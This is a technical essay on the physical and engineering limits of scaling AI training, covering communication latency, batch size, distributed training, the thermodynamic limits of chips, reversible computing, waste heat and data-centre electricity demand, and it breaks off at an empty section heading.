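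Expert parallelism slows down when its traffic has to travel further. *X-MoE* (2025) measured the communication delay on the Frontier supercomputer and found it roughly stable between 32 and 256 GPUs, but sharply higher beyond that. A Frontier rack holds up to 256 GPUs, so larger groups have to use the busier network between racks.

### Why utilisation falls as chips are added

Utilisation, or model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of the chips' peak operations that the model actually uses:

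utilisation = FLOP the model needs / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × time)

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second in tests of a 70-billion-parameter model. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this is about 300 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% utilisation on a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion. The engineers tested clusters of 32 to 4,096 GPUs, and the largest ran at about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. Once the software was stable, the main bottleneck was communication between GPUs.

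Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text, and still wants to finish in three months. The run needs 100 times the compute and therefore 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, the run also needs ten times as many steps, so each step must take a tenth of the time. Each step requires ten times as much arithmetic, but this is split across 100 times as many chips, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

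Smaller pieces of work have lower arithmetic intensity, which brings them closer to the memory-bound side of the roofline. For example, halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them eightfold, but the data movement only fourfold. Arithmetic also shrinks faster than the traffic between chips. Eventually moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, and utilisation falls.

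### The two thresholds

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches through the ways of splitting a run and picks the fastest. Their main assumptions are:

- The run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla" rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute.
- The batch is about 4 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows as the sixth root of compute, so a millionfold larger run uses a batch ten times as large.
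- The number of layers grows slowly with model size, and at about the same rate as the batch.
- Chips come in groups of eight with fast links inside each group and a slower network between groups. They never fail.

The model leaves out some smaller operations and assumes that tokens divide evenly among experts. Most of these simplifications are optimistic, and the authors expect real runs to do worse. The batch-size assumption is more cautious.

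If efficient scaling is taken to end when utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, the limit for dense models on H100s is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with roughly 15 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The dense-model limit is slightly higher on the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic improved faster than its memory and network.

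Runs can grow past this threshold at a higher cost. When bandwidth is the limit, utilisation falls roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times as many chips would run at half the utilisation and do four times as much work. Latency, the delay before a message arrives or a calculation starts, is harder to overcome because adding chips doesn't shorten it.

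The latency limit follows from a simple condition. The number of steps times the minimum time for a step can't exceed the length of the run. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with a batch of B tokens it needs 20N/B steps. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications one after the other on the way forward and two on the way back, and each takes at least some time t, however many chips share it. With L layers, the minimum time for a step is 4Lt. Therefore:

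(20N/B) × 4Lt ≤ run length, or N ≤ (run length × B) / (80Lt)

Epoch AI uses t = 9 microseconds, 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and communication adds a similar delay. With Epoch AI's values, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows 1.8 billion steps. Those steps would process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with about 360 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and no larger run could finish in three months.

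The largest possible N is proportional to both the batch size and the length of the run, and compute is proportional to N². Doubling either the batch size or the run length therefore quadruples the compute of the largest possible run. The threshold for utilisation has the same form, (batch size × run length / layers)², so small errors in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. The authors say their simplified estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

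### How many years of growth remain

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in early 2032. At fourfold growth, the rate that *From AGI to ASI* gives for the last decade, it would reach those sizes in early 2028 and early 2033.

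Developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, and Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from benchmark scores, so a larger run than Grok 4 may already have happened. If none has, and fivefold growth resumes from late 2026, the date for reaching 2 × 10²⁸ moves to early 2029. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that reaching this size would take "around 3 years", starting from a largest run of 5 × 10²⁵. But that 400-fold increase would take about four years at the growth of 4–5 times a year that it assumed.

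The supply of chips at one site may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ in the same time. Hyperion would need five months to reach 2 × 10²⁸, and it would still be scaling efficiently at that point because a longer run raises the threshold.

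Training for longer helps only up to a point. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to this. But a longer run with a fixed end date must start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, as Epoch AI estimates, the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects developers to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A nine-month run would raise both thresholds about ninefold, and further growth would then have to come from more or faster chips.

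### Larger batches

A larger batch lets more chips work at the same time and reduces the number of steps. It also gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit runs out once the gradient is accurate enough. In the usual approximation, the improvement from one step is

largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half as much progress as it would with an infinitely large batch. Doubling a much smaller batch nearly doubles the progress per step, but the extra tokens in a much larger batch are mostly wasted.

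The growth rate of the critical batch size may affect these limits more than any property of the chips. Epoch AI replaced its sixth-root assumption with a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the batch grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. This raised the training compute at which utilisation falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula gives a batch of about 106 million tokens, compared with 27 million under the sixth-root assumption. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the higher threshold around the end of 2030.

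Later work mostly supports the faster growth. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) calls growth with the square root of training tokens the standard finding, and its own measurements are consistent with it. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical batch depends mostly on the amount of training data and little on model size. Better training methods may also help. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no change in the final error across batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang's formula would put the critical batch for such a run at about 0.9 million tokens, although the two papers may not be using the same definition. Applying this result to a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is a very long extrapolation, because that run would use about 25,000 times as much text.

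Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried an even faster growth rate, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which raised the threshold to 3 × 10³³. They called this "rather optimistic", and *Power Lines* (2025) adds another reason for doubt: it treats DeepSeek's formula as an estimate of the batch size that gives the best model, not the critical batch size. So 3 × 10³⁰ seems a better central guess than 2 × 10²⁸ or 3 × 10³³. Papers such as *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cite the original thresholds.

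All of this assumes developers can find enough text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens and found a limit beyond which adding GPUs or training time no longer reduced the error.

### Faster links between more chips

Better hardware can raise the thresholds too, and raises them much further when several parts improve together. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of dense models on H100s, utilisation falls once a training run reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Cutting every delay tenfold raises that threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, connecting all the chips at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. When only one bottleneck is relieved, the other limits the run, much as Malthusians argue about chips and electricity.

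The authors doubt that hardware will achieve all of this, and expect better links to gain at most a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Optical links could connect larger groups of chips at high speed, but they would still have to reduce latency. Wider models with fewer layers would also help because they need fewer sequential operations, but researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance.

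Money could run out first. At rental prices from September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over several sites mainly gets around the shortage of power and chips at any one site. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

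If the sites synchronise at every step, they need enormous bandwidth between them. DiLoCo (Distributed Low Communication) avoids this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending out the total change in its parameters. The changes from all the sites are then combined into a common model, which is sent back to each site. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the sites may need to synchronise only once every 500 steps, which cuts this traffic about 500-fold.

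DiLoCo does not reduce tensor or pipeline traffic inside each site, and each site must still take its steps in order. It avoids the latency limit only to the extent that many sites working separately make as much progress as one site taking more steps. It is in effect another way of using a larger batch, and may also hit diminishing returns.

The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The paper cautions that the method could work better or worse than expected at larger scales.

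### Reinforcement learning

Developers now use part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Chips can generate these answers separately and need only receive updated parameters. This work is therefore much easier than ordinary training to spread across a large cluster or several sites, although generating text leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

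But reinforcement learning has a latency limit of its own. In the earlier H100 example, an answer of 10,000 tokens took about three and a half minutes. If the model must finish its answers before each update, a three-month run can fit only about 38,000 updates, or 3,800 if the answers are ten times as long. Faster memory would raise these numbers in proportion. Developers can also start the next answers before the update is ready, but the model then learns from an older version's answers.

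## How close is computing to its thermodynamic limits?

Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. An H100 releases about 240 million times that amount for each 16-bit operation. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that CMOS chips like the H100 can become about 200 times as energy-efficient, which would close only a small part of the gap. At recent rates, that improvement would take until roughly 2040. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go much further, though the first prototypes save about 30% of the energy.

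### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Imagine a one-bit memory made of a box with a single gas molecule in it. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. To erase the bit without knowing its value, we take out the partition between the halves and push a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left. Squeezing a one-molecule gas into half its volume at a constant temperature T takes at least this much work:

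kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The molecule's average energy does not change, so all of the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The same limit applies to other kinds of memory because total entropy can't fall. Entropy depends on the number of states a system could be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none, so erasing the bit must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, the surroundings therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

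A machine with an endless supply of blank memory would never have to erase anything. But blank memory is a resource that takes energy to prepare, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. A machine that reuses its memory can handle at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

### Why an H100 uses so much more

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. The ratio of 240 million is that figure divided by the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit, but each operation involves many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get one 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits, and real circuits lose far more because they build the multiplication out of small gates that discard information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any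 of three input pairs.

Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, an operation takes about 15,000 switches. Each switch then uses about 47 attojoules (47 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), or 16,500 times the Landauer limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites 100,000 times the limit as typical for logic gates.

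Chips use more energy than the Landauer limit partly because they must be reliable. An energy barrier keeps a transistor in its state, and the chance that random thermal motion carries it over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier were only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance would be one half and the bit would be useless. With 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, an H100 has about 10²⁵ opportunities for an error each day. To average only one error a day, it would need barriers of about 58 kT, or 83 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors abruptly, so this energy turns into heat at each switch.

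Wires dissipate even more energy. Charging and discharging a wire releases CV² of heat, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. A wire 100 nanometres long, about the spacing between transistors on the H100, has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ farads. Charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts releases 10 aJ, or 3,400 times the Landauer limit, and most signals travel much further.

### How much further CMOS can go

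Ho and colleagues add up the energy of switching transistors and of charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They then choose a plausible range for each quantity, assuming a chip optimised as far as physics and manufacturing might allow. The ranges are for 4-bit operations, which need much less circuitry than 16-bit ones.

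| | Today | At the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 100 aJ or more for a gate | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Switches per operation | about 15,000 (16-bit, H100) | 30–3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance | 2 picofarads per cm | 0.2–2 picofarads per cm |
| Average wire length | 100–240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

Voltage matters a great deal because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the difference between on and off would be so small that correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy saving. Below about 0.2 volts, circuits also run so slowly that leakage wastes as much energy as the lower voltage saves. Wire capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no reduction over the following 15 years.

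Ho and colleagues draw random values from these ranges many times and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

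The upper end of their ranges is too optimistic. If every wire parameter took its most favourable value, the average wire would carry about a sixth of one electron's charge, which is impossible. Few of the random draws come close to that combination, so it probably has little effect on the central estimate. The conversion from 4 bits to 16 matters more. The multiplier figures given earlier roughly support it, since a 32-bit multiplication took between 3.4 and 6.2 times as much energy as a 16-bit one. But the H100 only doubles its speed when the number of bits halves. If energy were proportional to the number of bits, the room for improvement would be 840-fold.

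The estimate also leaves out the energy used to access external memory, because it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. In the earlier example of an H100 generating text for one user, reading the parameters took 3.9 joules per token and the arithmetic took 0.14. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the total would fall by less than 4%. The 207-fold figure is therefore a better guide to training, where chips reuse each number many times, than to generating text for a few users.

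Some engineers are less hopeful about CMOS. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional CMOS logic as "fast approaching practical limits" and argues for reversible chips. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible chips from their calculation, along with analog chips and chips that compute inside memory.

### Getting closer to the Landauer limit

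Forethought takes its figure of about 2 orders of magnitude within the present paradigm from Ho and colleagues. Its figure of about 6 comes from a much simpler calculation. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ of these operations per joule. Forethought puts current chips at 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The H100 reaches only about 3 × 10¹² at 8 bits, which is 7 orders of magnitude below the limit.

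This calculation leaves out wires and any margin for reliability. Allowing 83 times the minimum energy for each erasure, as in the error calculation above, would reduce the 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 4.6. Forethought calls its work a rough research note. Its figure of 6.5 is best read as an upper limit for machines that erase information, and no one knows how to build one that reaches it.

A single memory bit can operate close to the thermodynamic limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. It works at −269 °C, and the energy needed for refrigeration removes much of its claimed millionfold energy advantage over today's chips. Even a perfect refrigerator would turn each joule of heat at that temperature into 72 joules at room temperature, which would cut the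 advantage to about 14,000-fold. In general, cooling can't beat the Landauer limit, because the minimum heat falls in proportion to temperature but the energy needed to pump out each joule rises by the same factor.

### How many years of improvement remain

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), energy efficiency has doubled about every two years. Ho and colleagues cite a longer doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, an improvement of about 29% a year. The table's starting year is 2022 for the H100 and 2025 for Forethought's estimate.

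| Remaining improvement | Used up at 40% a year | Used up at 29% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-fold (CMOS, low) | 2034 | 2037 |
| 207-fold (CMOS, central) | 2038 | 2043 |
| 1,000-fold (CMOS, high) | 2043 | 2049 |
| 3-million-fold (Landauer limit) | 2069 | 2083 |

NVIDIA has already achieved some of this improvement. According to figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cited in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), 8-bit operations per watt rose by 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. If these second-hand figures are right, efficiency has improved 2.7-fold in four years, or about 28% a year, and the central estimate leaves room for about another 77-fold improvement.

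Smaller transistors alone would use up the remaining room for efficiency gains slowly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest experimental process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021 and could reach the market within five years. Gaining another factor of 77 would take about eight steps of that size, or 40 years if each step took five. An improvement of 40% a year therefore also depends on better chip design and lower numerical precision.

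Efficiency gains are small compared with the growth in demand. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 207-fold gain in efficiency would offset just over three years of growth, but might take sixteen years to achieve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year because compute has grown much faster than efficiency.

Training runs will probably hit other limits before thermodynamic ones. Ho and colleagues calculate that a run could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year if its chips reached the central estimate of the CMOS limit and it used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021. In the earlier estimate, network delays would limit a three-month run to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

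### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure. A gate erases nothing if its outputs determine its inputs. Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of a gate that takes two bits, returns the first unchanged, and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate twice restores both bits. Designers can also make an AND gate reversible by keeping both inputs and writing the result onto a third, blank bit.

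Those extra bits soon pile up, and erasing them would release the heat after all. Charles Bennett's standard solution is to copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns every other bit to its blank state. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine has to store its intermediate results in the meantime. It can save memory by clearing some results early and recomputing them later, but that takes more time. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) draws on research into this trade-off that dates back to at least 1990.

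For a practical chip, the main attraction is recovering the energy in its wires and transistors, which is thousands of times larger than the Landauer limit. When an ordinary gate connects a wire to a fixed voltage, current rushes in and the wire's resistance turns ½CV² into heat. If the supply instead raises its voltage gradually over a time t, much longer than the wire's natural charging time RC (its resistance times its capacitance), the heat is only about

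CV² × RC / t

The circuit can recover most of the stored energy by lowering the voltage just as gradually, but the charge needs a conducting path back to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that this path exists only if the circuit un-computes its result, so a gate that discards information loses energy on the scale of a full switch.

In the formula, doubling the time halves the heat. *RENESIS*, a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, likewise assumes that energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. At present prices, slowing chips down would cost more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. If chips ran at a tenth of the speed, a data centre would need ten of them to do the same work. It would spend an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 on electricity.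 Slower chips would make more sense where no more power can be bought, or if chips become much cheaper. The energy savings are also limited, because transistors leak current even when they aren't switching.

Reversible circuits also need more space. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that chip area will increase when designers replace ordinary gates with reversible ones. The technology may suit AI better than most other uses. *RENESIS* recommends it for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, and AI's large matrix multiplications fit that description.

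### Prototypes of reversible chips

Michael Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The most prominent recent attempt at a reversible chip is Ice River, a test chip from the London start-up Vaire. Its on-chip power supply passes energy back and forth like a pendulum so that later operations can reuse it.

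Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives Ice River's energy-recovery factor at 500 MHz as 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. A factor of 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which matches the figure of around 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Vaire claimed in 2025 that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the results.

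A 1.41-fold gain equals about one year of ordinary progress at 40% a year. Ice River also uses a 22 nm process, which is several generations old, so its result doesn't show that a reversible chip can beat a modern conventional one. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". Vaire intends its second chip to compete on power, performance and area.

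t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) describes Vaire as having made a promising component but needing further demonstrators. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. For AI, that would require a full processor with competitive speed and cost, and so far the company has shown shift registers and adders. The "thermodynamic" chip in ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) is a different idea, which uses random fluctuations to compute.

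### What the brain's 20 watts show

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence at that power is physically possible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An H100 has about the same peak speed but uses 35 times as much power.

By this measure the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, using about 7 million times the Landauer limit for each one. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that CMOS could become almost six times as efficient as the brain, even at 16 bits. But nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to. If Carlsmith's guess is a hundred times too high, an H100 is already more efficient than a brain, and if it is a hundred times too low, CMOS may never match the brain's efficiency.

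The energy gap between AI training and human learning may be due more to software than to chips. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many. At the H100's peak efficiency, that training would have used about 18,000 times as much energy as the human's learning. A factor of 500 comes from more operations and only about 36 from more energy per operation. Forethought doesn't treat the brain as the limit for learning, since evolution had to work within biological constraints and people spend little of their lives in focused study.

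*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 watts used by a modern GPU that still falls short of human reasoning. The comparison is incomplete, because one GPU can serve dozens of people at once, and developers can copy a trained model, whereas every human has to learn from scratch. The brain shows that a very different machine can reason on little power, but we can't infer from it when anyone could build such a machine, or that it would be made of transistors.

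### Waste heat on a planetary scale

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. If energy use keeps growing exponentially, that heat must eventually warm the planet, however efficient the chips are. The time until growth reaches any fixed limit is

years = ln(limit / present use) / growth rate

Under exponential growth, the time to reach a limit increases only with the logarithm of that limit, so even enormous limits are only a few lifetimes away. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this to the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and they find that reaching 100 °C would take about 22,000 times present energy use. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so growth of 15% a year would get there in 67 years.

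Dangerous warming would come sooner. Under the same law, and ignoring climate feedbacks, waste heat of about 250 times present energy use would raise Earth's average temperature by 3 °C. At 15% annual growth, waste heat would reach that level in 37 years.

But the 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) a year. By their figures, total energy use grew by only 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate boiling is 467 years away. If data centres alone grew at 15% a year from their actual use of about 1.6 EJ, they would reach that point in about 107 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. Starting from 1.5%, it wouldn't do so until 2052 even if all other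 use stopped growing, or until closer to 2058 if other use grew at 2–3% a year.

Recent growth rates can't plausibly continue for a century. If AI's total electricity use doubled every year, as the power for training frontier models has, it would exceed the world's present energy use in about a decade. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow growth before then, including the price of electricity and a shortage of training data. The source of the energy also matters. Zhu and Zhu note in their first paper that solar and wind power redirect heat the Earth was already receiving, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat.

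That first paper describes four possible paths for the planet's heat but does not measure a growth rate for AI. In their second paper, Zhu and Zhu calculate that warming the Earth by a further 0.3 °C, to the 1.5 °C threshold, would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would reach the threshold in 6.5 years.

Very little of that heat comes from AI. The Earth gains it mainly because greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's direct heat "currently a minor factor". The 1.6 EJ that data centres use is less than 0.01% of the annual gain. Zhu and Zhu suggest that unchecked AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even for five years, AI's waste heat would have to average 6,500 EJ a year, about ten times all the energy the world now uses. If data centres' energy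 use grew 15% a year, it would reach about 3.4 EJ a year in that time. Over the next decade, emissions from the power plants that supply AI can affect the climate far more than the heat from its chips.

Forethought's estimate of how far chip production could grow gives a more useful sense of scale. Forethought assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world now captures. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, and a 207-fold gain in efficiency would then allow about 60 million times as much compute. If AI compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that limit in eleven years.

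## Can electricity supply keep up?

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. The world can generate that much, but delivering it quickly to particular sites is harder, especially in the United States, where a new power plant can wait more than four years for a grid connection. AI companies can avoid much of the delay by paying more. Until the end of 2027, a shortage of memory chips may limit them at least as much as electricity does.

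### How much electricity AI uses

The IEA's total for data centre electricity use was 17% higher in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), projects that these data centres will triple their consumption by 2030 while conventional ones increase theirs by 40%. Those projections match the IEA's totals only if AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total. The third row of the table uses that estimate.

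| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All data centres (TWh) | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| The same, as average power in gigawatts (GW) | 47 | 55 | 108 |
| AI-focused data centres (TWh) | 113 | 170 | 510 |

This projection assumes a sharp slowdown, since tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If growth continued at 50% a year, AI-focused data centres would use about 1,300 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects all data centres to use. The IEA thinks bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing make faster growth unlikely in the near term, so its central projection already includes a mild version of the Malthusian view.

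AI companies and researchers who extend recent trends get higher estimates. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues. Capacity is the most a site can draw, so it is higher than average use, but that explains only part of the difference.

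Forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. More recently, Brookings cited an estimate that data centres could use 1,050 TWh by 2026, but their consumption would have to more than double in a single year to reach that level.

### The largest sites

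Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. These figures cover only computing equipment. Adding cooling and other overheads at Epoch AI's default rates gives about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, which reverses their order. The ranking is also uncertain because Epoch AI expects one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

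Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, and four others should exceed 1,500 MW by the end of that year.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

The power a data centre needs depends on how fast it computes and how efficient it is:

power = computing rate / efficiency

Power, in watts, equals the computing rate, in FLOP/s, divided by efficiency, in FLOP per joule. If the computing rate triples in a year and efficiency rises by 50%, power doubles. The same formula gives the growth in efficiency when the growth rates of power and computing are known.

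| | Growth in computing rate a year | Growth in power a year | Implied growth in efficiency a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.43-fold |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers. The second uses the doubling times in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which are seven months for computing capacity and ten months for power. The efficiency gain these imply is close to the 40% annual improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI measured separately.

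The power a training run needs also depends on how long it lasts. If compute grows fourfold a year while runs get 1.4 times longer and chips 1.4 times more efficient, power has to double each year. This matches the yearly doubling Epoch AI reports for frontier training. If compute grew fivefold a year, power would have to grow about 2.6-fold.

If the largest AI site needs 1 GW in late 2026 and that figure doubles every year, the largest site will need 16 GW in 2030. This is almost 30% of the combined average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025, and more than twice the output of the largest American power plant, which Ostrovsky puts at about 7 GW.

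This extrapolation is a poor forecast. Doubling every ten months would give 28 GW by late 2030, while Epoch AI's older study projected 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer that year. Known construction plans also fall behind the trend. Yearly doubling from New Carlisle's present size would give about 2.9 GW by the time Fairwater reaches 2.3 GW. A developer could still beat Fairwater's date, since some large sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

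A 16 GW site may also be too expensive. The Abilene project should cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, so 16 GW at the same price would cost more than $500 billion. By comparison, the IEA expects five large technology companies to invest a total of about $700 billion in 2026. But a developer could spread the work across several sites, so total demand could keep growing even if no single site reached 16 GW.

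### Waiting for a grid connection

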